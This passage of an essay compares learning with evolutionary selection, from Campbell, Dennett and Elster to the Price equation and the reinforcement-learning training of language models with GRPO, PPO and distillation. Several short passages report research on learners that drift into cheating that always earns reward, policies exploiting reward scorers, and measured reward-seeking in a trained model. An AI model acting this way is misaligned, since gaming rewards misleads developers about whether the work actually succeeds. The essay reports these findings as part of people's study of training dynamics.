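Matching Bayesian updating to the replicator equation is one of several attempts to fit foresight into the selection view. Foresight is hard to fit because a person who sees that a bridge is rotten and stays off it produces no bad outcome to select against. Philosophers noticed this problem long before anyone built agents that plan. The older reply is that selection happens inside the person, where imagined options compete and the bad ones are rejected before the person acts on them. A newer reply, from evolutionary theory, describes selection in mathematical terms general enough to include learning by prediction.

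### Campbell's inner selectors

Campbell, who coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, described the growth of knowledge as blind variation and selective retention. He knew that most human thinking does not look blind, and he explained this with the *vicarious selector*. In Principia Cybernetica Web's summary, the mind remembers knowledge that survived earlier trials and compares new trials with it before they face the environment. One of Campbell's examples was a ship's radar. The beam sweeps in every direction, and the ship detects a rock by its echo instead of by hitting it.

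These selectors form a nested hierarchy, because a selector can itself vary and be tested by another. A liking for sweet food is an inborn selector that stands in for nourishment. A rat with this liking can learn within days which berries to eat, without other rats having to starve first. The substitute is imperfect, since rats also like saccharin, which has no calories. A learned critic adds another level by standing in for reward, as reward stands in for survival.

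Campbell also claimed that every such shortcut came from blind variation and selective retention, and that each still uses some blind trial and error when it operates. A critic trained by temporal-difference learning is hard to reconcile with this claim. Campbell's 1960 paper counts a new trial as blind only if it makes no use of the direction of the last error. If a critic values a state at 1 and the episode then ends without reward, the critic lowers its estimate. A blind process would sometimes raise the estimate instead and keep whichever change worked better. The rule for correcting estimates may itself have evolved by blind variation, at least in animals, but that would not settle whether learning under the rule is selection.

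### Popper's hypotheses and Dennett's inner environment

The philosopher Karl Popper said something similar about scientific theories. An animal with a false belief about what is safe to eat may die of it, but a scientist can put a belief into words, criticise it and drop it, so that the hypothesis is eliminated instead of the scientist. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper wrote that Einstein and an amoeba both proceed by trial and the elimination of error, but Einstein looks for his errors on purpose. Popper's account is closer to pure selection than planning is, because scientists normally test a hypothesis with a real experiment at some point, whereas a planner that rejects a plan in imagination does so without trying it.

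Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, gave a more general argument in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975). A theory of intelligence explains nothing if it relies on some part of the mind that is already intelligent. Natural selection avoids this circle because it produces good designs through steps that need no intelligence, and Thorndike's law of effect does the same for learning. Dennett thought this was why psychologists kept returning to the law, even though it failed to explain how people often act sensibly in situations they have never met. To address this, he proposed that the brain produces candidate actions and tests them in an inner environment, shaped by evolution and past learning, which strengthens some and discards others before the body acts.

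Dennett's argument shows that foresight needs no hidden intelligence, but selection is not the only process that can produce it without one. A critic can also be corrected mechanically, by following the gradient of its errors. Backpropagation, which makes such corrections practical in multilayer networks, became widely known only in 1986, so Dennett had fewer alternatives to consider when he wrote. He could still ask who or what designed the correction rule, and the answer would be an engineer or evolution.

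In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett sorted creatures into four ascending levels. *Darwinian* creatures have inborn designs and survive or die by them. *Skinnerian* creatures try actions and repeat those that are reinforced. *Popperian* creatures try actions in an inner environment first. *Gregorian* creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools from their culture, above all words. A REINFORCE agent is Skinnerian, and a program that searches a tree of moves is Popperian. An actor-critic system does not clearly fit any level, because it acts before it evaluates, as a Skinnerian creature does, but its reinforcement comes from a forecast.

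### Elster on accepting a loss

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described natural selection as a machine that climbs locally, taking each change that is an improvement at the time and rejecting each one that is not. He thought human choice stops resembling selection when people turn down a gain now because a larger one will come later, or accept a loss now because it opens the way to a gain.

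A hypothetical clonal organism has three possible forms, A, B and C, with fitnesses of 1, 0.9 and 1.5. One mutation leads from A to B and another from B to C. A planner who knew this would go through B to C at once, while selection in a population of A's keeps removing B's, though slowly. In a population of a million, with each mutation occurring once in 100,000 births, about 100 individuals carry B at any time, and they produce a C roughly once in 1,000 generations. Somewhat more than half of these C's found a lasting line, so the population takes about 1,700 generations to reach C. This depends on a chance mutation in a line of B's before selection removes it, and success quickly becomes unlikely if several steps in a row lower fitness.

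Elster's argument is about how designs improve, and it allows for designs that give up an immediate benefit for a later one. Squirrels store nuts because ancestors that stored them left more descendants. Similarly, REINFORCE can teach an agent to give up reward early in an episode for more reward later, because the return counts both. But neither process adopts a worse policy in order to reach a better one, except by chance. The deterministic policy gradient doesn't do this either, although it relies on a critic. Under Elster's distinction, gradient learning therefore belongs with natural selection, and only planning before acting clearly does not.

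A defender of the selection account could reply that the competing variants are whole plans. The plan "go through B to C" ends at 1.5 and the plan "stay at A" ends at 1, so selecting the better plan never requires accepting a loss. This defense works only because the planner has a value for C before any agent has gone through B.

### The four conditions among imagined options

An imagined option gains only if the agent considers it. If considering counts as trying, the first condition of pure selection holds. In AlphaZero's search, for example, a move that no simulation follows ends with a share of zero. The second condition fails because the agent uses a forecast in place of the real outcome. The controllers that evolved inside a learned model of a video game, for instance, were selected for how well they did in the model rather than in the game itself.

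Imagined options can arise more or less blindly. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by how likely a person is to come up with it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. He concludes that creativity is inversely related to "sightedness". On this account, a chess program is sighted when it proposes a strong move because such moves have won before. It is closer to blind when its search finds a strong move to which its network had assigned a low probability. Planners do both, and the sighted proposals make it feasible to search through so many possible moves.

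The fourth condition, that variants keep their form while their shares change, fits a choice from a fixed menu but not the Sokoban network, which redrew a route when it met an obstacle. Gabora (2013) makes a related objection about Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch affected the criteria for judging the next, so in her view the sketches were never members of one generation among which Picasso could select. This objection applies less to a game program, because its network keeps the same weights throughout a search and would give a position the same value in the first simulation as in the last. People who plan a painting or a career may have no such fixed standard.

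Some theorists think that the brain contains selection in a more literal sense. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, build on this idea to reinterpret the whole field in evolutionary terms. An earlier paper had named the three dogmas: researchers model environments more carefully than agents, treat learning as a search for a solution, and assume that a single reward can express any goal. Hamidi and Deacon suggest treating learning as open-ended adaptation and replacing the reward to maximize with a minimal criterion, such as surviving to reproduce, which many different behaviours can meet.

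For this to describe learning within a lifetime, something in the brain has to replicate. The immunologist Gerald Edelman proposed selection among groups of neurons, modelled on selection among immune cells. In later work by Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues, patterns of activity replicate. In one of their simulations, each small network in a population produces a sequence, and the sequences that solve a problem better are copied into neighbouring networks. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that such mechanisms are hypothetical and that research on their neural basis is sparse. They also grant that look-ahead search can be quicker when an agent has an accurate model, can represent the possible solutions and can check them with little effort, and they see evolutionary mechanisms as working alongside it. If the brain does copy patterns in this way, imagined options would really be a population, but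 the copying would still depend on an inner score, so the requirement of real outcomes would still not be met.

### An evaluator built by evolution

A simulation can test Campbell's claim that inner selectors come from blind variation. Natural selection gets very little information from each life. The computer scientist David Ackley told Kevin Kelly, for the book *Out of Control*, that he had looked for the least informative teacher and settled on death. An animal's senses supply far more information, but *Learning and evolution* points out that this information shows only indirectly how well the animal is doing. Evolution may be able to turn it into reinforcement signals that the animal generates itself.

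Ackley and Michael Littman built a world in which that could happen, and published the work in 1991. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the design. Agents move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each has two neural networks. An *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses into a number for how good its situation is. Its weights come from the agent's genes and never change during the agent's life. An *action network* chooses the moves. Its weights are also inherited, but they change as the agent learns. There is no outside reward and no programmed measure of fitness. Agents that collect enough energy reproduce, with mutations, and agents that starve or meet a predator die.

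The learning signal is the change in the evaluation from one moment to the next:

$$r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$$

This is the temporal-difference error with no reward and no discounting. If a step towards a plant raises the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.7, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in that situation. An agent whose inherited evaluation network rated predators highly would learn to approach them just as readily, and no experience could correct the network. Evaluation networks therefore change across generations by something close to pure selection, because mutation is blind and only an agent's survival and offspring determine whether its network is passed on. Within a lifetime, the agent instead uses an internal forecast to change its behaviour.

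Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived. Those that both evolved and learned lasted longest, followed closely by those that only learned, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original study reported few statistics, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, with a limit of 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used *decision lists*, short ordered sets of if-then rules with soft thresholds, instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps until the last agent died.

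| Agents | Neural networks | Decision lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | – |
| Random walk (no policy) | 864 | 864 |

Evolution lengthened the neural agents' survival by 61 steps when they could learn, but shortened it by 68 when they could not, which was worse than moving at random. Selection did poorly here, but Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo limited runs to 2,000 steps because of their hardware, which left little time for generations to pass. The limit also makes the best populations' advantage look smaller than it was, since 12 per cent of the neural populations that evolved and learned were still alive at the end, as were 23 per cent of those with decision lists.

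The survival figures are weak evidence that evolution built a useful critic. The agents that only learned outlasted the fixed networks by 109 steps, even though selection had not shaped their evaluators. Perhaps almost any learning helps an agent that would otherwise keep walking into a wall. The genes in the original experiment are more informative. In early generations, the genes for rating nearby food as good stayed much the same across the population, while those for the initial action weights varied. Apparently selection preserved the goal, and agents learned the behaviour. Later the pattern reversed, because agents had come to approach food from birth and no longer needed to learn to do so.

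This is a version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which a learned behaviour becomes inborn because learners survive long enough for the right mutations to appear. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect in this model or measured its strength. They also describe a simpler demonstration by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which a network has 20 connections and only one of the 1,048,576 possible settings works. Genes fix some connections and leave others open, and each individual makes 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. With ten connections correctly fixed and ten open, an individual has a 62 per cent chance of finding the answer. In the experiments, evolution found a fully correct set of genes with the help of this learning and never without it. Here the guesses are blind, as Campbell required, but they still change which genes selection among individuals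 can find.

### Frank's general law of learning

The other defence leaves the agent's insides alone and generalises the equations. Frank starts with the selection term of the Price equation, the covariance between relative fitness $w$ and a trait $\theta$. A covariance equals a variance multiplied by a slope, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\, f$$

where $f$ is the slope of relative fitness on the trait. In the earlier field of plants, half were 10 cm tall and half 20 cm, which gives a variance of 25. Relative fitness rose from 0.5 to 1.5 over those 10 cm, a slope of 0.1 per centimetre. The product is 2.5 cm, the same selection term as before. With many traits, the variance becomes a matrix $M$ and the slope becomes a list of slopes. Adding the transmission term and random noise gives what Frank calls the force-metric-bias law:

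$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

The *force* $f$ pushes the parameters towards better performance, and the *metric* $M$ determines how far each parameter moves in response. The *bias* $b$ covers changes in the parameters themselves, and $\xi$ is noise that averages to zero.

As the members of a population become more alike, the slope $f$ approaches the ordinary gradient of performance at one point. Frank argues that an update depends only on the quantities in the law, so the law also applies to a single learner, which has one set of parameters and no population. On this view, many familiar methods differ mainly in their choice of $M$ and $b$.

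| Process | Metric $M$ | Bias $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance of traits in the population | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | The same step size for every parameter | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the local curvature | None |
| Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks | Rescaling based on past gradients | Momentum from past updates |

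Bayesian updating needs no such step, since its probabilities are already shares. For gradient descent, the step removes what a biologist would call selection. If every plant in the field were 15 cm tall, the variance would be zero and selection could not change the average height, however steep the slope. A gradient learner with a single parameter of 15 and a step size of 25 would still increase that parameter by 2.5. The formula is the same in both cases, but $M$ measures the variation present in a population, whereas an engineer chooses it for gradient descent.

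### An identity that fits every change

Frank describes natural selection and learning algorithms as special cases of one underlying process, but also states that the Price equation "tautologically" defines its rule for change, since relative fitness is simply a type's new share divided by its old one.

That makes the equation useless as evidence that a process is selection. Suppose a jar holds equal numbers of two kinds of atom, one stable and one with a half-life of a day. After a day, the unstable kind has fallen from half of the atoms to a third of those that haven't decayed. Its relative fitness was 2/3 and that of the stable kind was 4/3, and the selection term gives the change of −1/6 exactly, although nothing in the jar has reproduced, adapted or learned. The equation fits temporal-difference learning equally well, but that can't settle whether the learning resembles evolution. It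 can still help engineers compare algorithms or borrow a metric from one field for another.

The verbal form of the selection view has the same weakness. *Without Miracles* concedes that a selection theory of knowledge can become true by definition if one says that new knowledge must "of necessity" come from fumbling in the dark. Cziko replies that this doesn't make the theory false, and that it can be stated in a refutable form, as in Campbell's claim that blind variation is behind every real gain in knowledge. But that claim conflicts with the deterministic policy gradient, which improves a policy by moving it in a calculated direction. Campbell's defenders can fairly point out that the critic first had to be trained on random actions, but this supports only the much smaller claim that blind variation is one ingredient of learning.

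### What the transmission term measures

The Price equation becomes informative again if fitness is determined independently of the change it is meant to explain. For example, one can require a variant's fitness to reflect what happened when the agent tried it. Any policy change that trials of the variants do not account for then belongs in the transmission term, and its size has to be found empirically.

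Shared weights make this term large. Suppose an agent sets two switches, each with a starting probability of 0.5 of being on. It tries three of the four combinations, and REINFORCE then sums the updates, using a step size of 1 and the average reward, 2/3, as the baseline. The table compares a policy that has one score per combination with a policy that has one score per switch.

| Combination | Reward | Share before | Share after, separate scores | Share after, one score per switch |
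|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, off | 1 | 0.25 | 0.324 | 0.243 |
| Off, on | 1 | 0.25 | 0.324 | 0.243 |
| Off, off | 0 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.174 |
| On, on | Not tried | 0.25 | 0.232 | 0.339 |

With a separate score for each combination, the successful combinations become more common, as expected under selection. With one score per switch, they become slightly less common, and only the untried combination, with both switches on, becomes more common. The agent in effect treats "on" as good for each switch. That may be right, but turning both on could also blow a fuse.

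Under the tautological definition, the untried combination has a relative fitness of 1.36 and the whole change counts as selection. If fitness must come from trials, the untried combination has no fitness, so its gain has to be credited to the two successes, as though they had left offspring unlike themselves, and it counts as transmission. The policy has no critic and makes no explicit forecast, so generalization can separate learning from selection just as prediction does, and almost every modern policy is a network that generalizes.

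*PRICE-RL* (2026) turns this split into an algorithm for designing biological sequences such as proteins. Each update has a selection part $g_S$, which reweights sequences the policy already supports, and a transmission part $g_T$, which moves the policy into new regions. The algorithm tracks their balance with the *Price ratio*

$$\rho = \frac{|g_S|}{|g_S| + |g_T|}$$

so a selection part three times the size of the transmission part gives a ratio of 0.75. A controller steers the ratio towards a target that depends on how quickly rewards become unrelated as sequences grow more different.

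In tests on 149,361 variants of the protein GB1, PRICE-RL tied with AdaLead, an evolutionary search algorithm, when each could evaluate 500 sequences. With 8,000 evaluations it did 12.4 per cent better. It also found 2.5 times as many different sequences in the top 1 per cent at the same level of fitness. Another test used an artificial landscape in which small improvements lead away from the best sequence, much as in Elster's argument. With sequences up to 120 positions long, PRICE-RL found the best one in every run, while AdaLead missed it in up to 20 per cent of runs. Controlled transmission can thus, without any planning, get a learner past some obstacles that stop a more purely selective search.

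The two parts added up to the full update in all 1,600 checks on standard test landscapes, to the limit of the computer's precision. This confirms only the arithmetic, because the algorithm splits the update that way by design. Better evidence that the ratio measures something real comes from a test with a deliberately poor substitute for the true reward. The ratio gave a warning in all 16 runs, on average 18.6 rounds before an alarm based on the variance of the substitute reward. The split is also exact for policies that generate text one token at a time, as in language-model training, but this does not show which part is larger.

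### Biased variation in evolution

Transmission also occurs in biology, and defenders of the comparison can use this. Organisms do not fully meet the requirement that variants arise without regard to merit. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that natural selection gradually shapes how genes interact during development, much as training shapes the connections of a neural network. Mutations may be random, but development turns them into some kinds of body much more often than others, and past selection has influenced which kinds. For example, largely the same genes build the left and right front legs, so a mutation that lengthens one usually lengthens the other, and few animals are born lopsided. The shared score for each switch has a similar effect, because what worked in some combinations carries over to others.

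Evolution could in principle also pass on what individuals learn, as Lamarck believed. Ackley and Littman tested this with about a million simulated individuals on a computer with 16,000 processors. Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that the Lamarckian version found solutions almost twice as good as a Darwinian one on the complicated problems they examined. Hamidi and Deacon compare gradient-based learning to Lamarck's account and random variation to Darwin's. In a Lamarckian population, the transmission term points towards improvement because parents pass on the improvements they have already made.

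Biased development makes matching legs more likely than mismatched ones, but it produces longer and shorter pairs whether or not longer legs would help at the moment, and selection still has to sort them. By contrast, a critic that has learned that longer strides lose reward shifts the policy towards shorter ones before the agent takes another step. Both biases come from past outcomes, but the critic's bias depends on an estimate of what would be better now, and it can change direction as soon as that estimate changes.

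## Selection and evaluation in the training of language models

A language model's policy is its rule for choosing the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then usually train it to imitate chosen example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*), and finally they train it by reinforcement learning on answers it writes itself. In this last stage, common practice has moved towards selection. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, explains that most early work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, while recent work on reasoning uses GRPO, which has no critic.

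### GRPO with a group of four answers

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traces GRPO to a 2024 paper by Zhihong Shao and colleagues and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A program or a judge scores each finished answer.
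3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It changes the weights to make every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

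If these were four organisms and the first had left all the offspring, their relative fitnesses would be 4, 0, 0 and 0. In the discrete replicator equation, a type's share grows by its relative fitness minus 1, which gives +3 for the first and −1 for the others. The GRPO advantages are the same numbers multiplied by 0.577. For any group with scores $r_i$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

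$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,(w_i - 1), \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\mu}$$

Within a group, then, the advantages are exactly proportional to relative fitness minus 1. Only the multiplier changes from one group to another.

| Correct answers out of four | Relative fitness minus 1 (correct / wrong) | GRPO advantage (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 / −1 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
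| 2 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 3 | +0.33 / −1 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage is only part of GRPO's update. Like REINFORCE, GRPO does not correct for how rarely an answer appears, so rare but useful behaviour spreads slowly.

Sampling also introduces chance. The research group Geodesic simulated RLOO, a rule equivalent to GRPO if the learner makes one update per batch and does not divide by the standard deviation. Two actions had the same high reward and the same initial probability, and a third had a lower reward. The average update is the same for both good actions, but in single runs the one that was sampled more often at first, by chance, tended to become dominant. This resembles genetic drift, with added feedback that amplifies early chance differences.

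In a second simulation, an honest method of doing a task succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while cheating always got the reward. If cheating was rare enough at the start, the learner first became honest and moved to cheating only after much more training. But when the updates came from small samples, in some runs the learner sampled a few cheats early and learned to cheat straight away. Geodesic says these simulations are toy models and do not prove what happens in language models.

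### Groups without variation

Just as selection cannot act on a population whose members are equally fit, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. *Priced, not passed* (2026) reports a complete failure of this kind in a project that tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to audit company accounts. After training to imitate a stronger model's work, Qwen3-8B always reported no findings. Its four attempts at each task got identical losses, so every advantage was zero and reinforcement learning never started. The original model was more erratic, but its attempts also got identical scores on the tasks used to check this.

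According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, a company that makes open-weight models, wanted its 501-billion-parameter model Beam to decline factual questions it could not answer. A correct answer scored 1, declining scored 0.5 and a wrong answer scored 0, so answering was worthwhile only if the model had a better than even chance of being right. But the model hardly ever declined, which left almost no examples of declining to reinforce. Reflection therefore first trained it to imitate examples, about two thirds of which declined to answer. The company then sampled 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded the questions whose responses all scored the same.

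Because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation, one refusal alongside three wrong answers, with scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, again has an advantage of 1.73. The update therefore pushes the model towards that refusal as hard as it would towards a single correct answer.

The training reduced confident errors, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. Reflection concludes that the training changed when the model answers and taught it no new facts. This is the expected result if training selects among existing behaviours.

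### Forecasting which behaviours will spread

The same report gives an equation, borrowed from population genetics, for how a behaviour spreads during GRPO. If a fraction $\pi$ of answers show the behaviour, and their scores are $g$ standard deviations above those of the other answers in the group, then its log-odds $L$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $k$ is a constant of the training set-up. Reflection calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes it the plain-gradient version. For the same $g$, a behaviour in 1 per cent of answers gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them. This is a second reason to plant a behaviour by imitation before trying to reinforce it.

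Reflection fitted $k$ on one run and measured everything else before reinforcement learning began. A companion equation for the reward then predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, which accounts for about 62 per cent of their variation. An alternative predictor, based only on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounts for about 21 per cent. A selection equation that predicts gains before training is better evidence than one fitted afterwards, but the runs all come from one company's work on one family of models, so the constant may not carry over to other companies' models.

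*Steepest Paths First* (2026) also measures before training and predicts what follows, in this case the length of answers. Under an ideal policy gradient, average length at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{E}[z]}{d\tau} = g_z \cdot g_R$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of the answer's length, $\tau$ is training time, and $g_z$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of average length and average reward with respect to the model's weights. Length can therefore change because the weights that raise reward also affect length. The paper compares its result to Russell Lande's equation from quantitative genetics, in which selection for one trait drags along others that share its genes. It tested the prediction against early GRPO training in three settings, and the same geometry explained why answers usually get longer and why a change of prompts and length limits could reverse the trend.

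### The Price equation during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation directly to LLM post-training. It calls a trait a *hitchhiker* if training makes it more or less common even though the reward function does not target it. Each possible answer to a prompt is a member of the population, and its relative fitness is its probability after an update divided by its probability before.

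The first experiment was a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Rewards depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A separate trait was more common among good answers in one case, more common among bad answers in another, and unrelated to quality in a third. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common in the first case and less common in the second. If none of the answers has the trait, it cannot spread, however useful it would be. This last result follows from the set-up. A language model is less restricted, because it gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability and its shared weights can make an answer more likely before it is sampled.

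The next test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the four options. The hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. Soubki and colleagues repeated each condition three times, then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model on 512 other questions.

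| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so following hints beats guessing only when the hints are right more often than that. This may be why hints that were right 25 per cent of the time had no effect. "Hitchhiking" is also a doubtful name for the result, because a model that follows hints that are right 90 per cent of the time earns rewards by doing so, which a biologist would call ordinary selection. In the paper's own comparison, by contrast, a widowbird's long tail spreads because it accompanies other qualities. The runs in which the model never learned to follow the hints look more like Geodesic's simulations, where early chance decided the outcome.

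In each condition, the Price equation's selection terms summed to within 0.016 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means following every hint. Another experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, and the slope's standard error or spread across runs was 0.07.

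These errors are necessarily small because the Price equation fits any change. The transmission term was zero here, either because a written answer keeps its traits or because the researchers froze the layers that produce the features. The remaining errors measure how well a sample of answers represents all the answers the model could write. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as accounting rather than forecasting.

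What the accounting cannot do is say why a trait went together with success. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses that question. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework that puts numbers on the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The purpose is practical, since a developer who knows which pressure spreads an unwanted trait can remove the cause. (One such trait is reward-seeking, which the toy model in *Physics of RL* links to more diverse training and which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) measured at four stages of training OpenAI's o3.)

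### Value models and credit for single steps

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which can show that the answer was below average but not which step contained the mistake. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* calls this a fundamental failure to assign credit.

PPO assigns credit to the parts of an answer by training a *value model*, a critic that, after each token, predicts the answer's final score. Suppose it predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.2 after a mistake in the second, and the finished answer is wrong and scores 0. The one-step errors are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. PPO using these one-step errors would reinforce the first step even though the answer failed, whereas GRPO would discourage all three steps equally. PPO's critic therefore makes it depart from selection in the same way as any actor-critic method.

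A value model works only if its forecasts are good. According to Hugging Face's *From GRPO to DAPO and GSPO*, GRPO dropped the value model because it had trouble with long texts and complex tasks. Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found in *VinePPO* (2024) that PPO's value models were barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical reasoning. They replaced the value model with a procedure that returns to a point in the middle of an answer, has the language model write several new endings, and averages their scores. This is closer to selection than a learned value model is, because a partial answer is valued by how well its actual continuations score.

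ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) kept the learned critic and tried to fix it by training it before it could influence the policy, using real final scores as its targets, and adjusting $\lambda$ to the length of each answer. With the same base model, VAPO scored 60 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 50 per cent for DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. Critics can therefore help, but they fell out of use because they are hard to train well on long answers and require a second large network, which GRPO avoids.

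A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). When choosing among many solutions to the same problem, it picked a correct one 78 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a model trained only on final results. This test used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not for training. DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 and gave them up, partly because steps are hard to define and partly because the policy can learn to exploit the scorer.

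GRPO may assign more credit to individual steps than it appears to. Sullivan and Koller, in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that under mild assumptions it is equivalent to training with a process reward estimated from the group's own results. If the correct answer and one wrong answer in the group of four above begin with the same sentence, that sentence gets an advantage of +1.73 from the first and −0.58 from the second. The average is +0.58, the advantage of an answer that scores 0.5, which is the mean score of the two answers. Genes get credit in the same way, by the average fitness of the organisms that carry them. However, GRPO can credit parts of an answer differently only where answers overlap. In an answer that shares nothing with the others, a mistake in the middle gets the same advantage as every other token.

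### Edited attempts and teachers

Some methods train on attempts the model never made. In *TrajEvolve*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with agents that carry out household tasks and shop online in text-based simulations. Suppose an agent successfully fetches some clothes but makes a pointless trip to the bathroom on the way. The program deletes a step from the record, along with any later steps that are impossible without it, and runs the rest again. If the task still succeeds, the step was redundant. A second model learns to recognise such steps, starting with about 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model.

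The program then produces improved versions of old attempts. It removes redundant steps, replaces badly formatted commands with the nearest valid ones, or goes back to just before a mistake and lets the agent continue from there. It runs the edited attempts to get real rewards and trains on them alongside ordinary ones. These new variants arise because of their expected merit, which breaks the third condition of pure selection, although real outcomes still decide how much they gain. Lamarck's theory fits this better than Darwin's, since the next policy inherits corrections made to its predecessor's behaviour.

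Imitation can also include selection. To fine-tune Beam on long documents, Reflection had another model write several answers to each prompt, kept the best one if it passed a threshold, and trained Beam to imitate it.

*Distillation* from a teacher does not require an outcome. In the *on-policy* form, the student generates an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Tokens the student did not choose can become more probable, and the student can learn as much from a wrong answer as from a right one. Reflection used reward to train two teachers, one for tasks such as coding and one for safety and helpfulness, in a process close to selection. It then merged them into the final model by on-policy distillation, so that model acquired their behaviour by copying.

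### How much one episode can teach

Copying is popular partly because it provides far more information than a pass-or-fail score. Such a score provides at most one *bit*, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If the model succeeds only once in 100 tries, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always failure, as expected. The table compares the upper limits on information for a 1,000-token answer written in 20 steps by a model with Beam's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

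| Signal | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 1% success | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, 50% success | 1 |
| Judge's score on a five-point scale | 2.3 |
| Right or wrong for each step | 20 |
| Teacher's preferred token at each position | about 17,000 |

The last figure is far more than a student would learn, because the student can already predict most of the teacher's choices. If each choice carried only a tenth of a bit, the total would be 100 bits, still 100 times the one bit that a pass-or-fail score can provide at most. A value model also produces a number for every token, but it learned to do so from earlier scores, so it spreads information from those scores over the answer without adding any from outside.

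Beam's reinforcement learning used more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. If each attempt had a pass-or-fail score, which holds at most one bit, every 100 million attempts would provide at most about 12.5 megabytes of scores, the size of a few photographs. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab used the same reasoning in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) to explain why reinforcement learning worked about as well when it adjusted only a very small set of added weights.

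In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on-policy distillation brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 74 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning from the same starting model reached 68 per cent and took about ten times the computing time. But a teacher's signal carries information about the teacher, so a laboratory with no better model to copy has to get its improvement from test results, each of which gives a single bit about whether an answer works.

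### From most to least like selection

Ordering the methods by what makes a token more likely gives a rough scale, with the closest to selection first.

| Method | What makes a token more likely | Main departure from pure selection |
|---|---|---|
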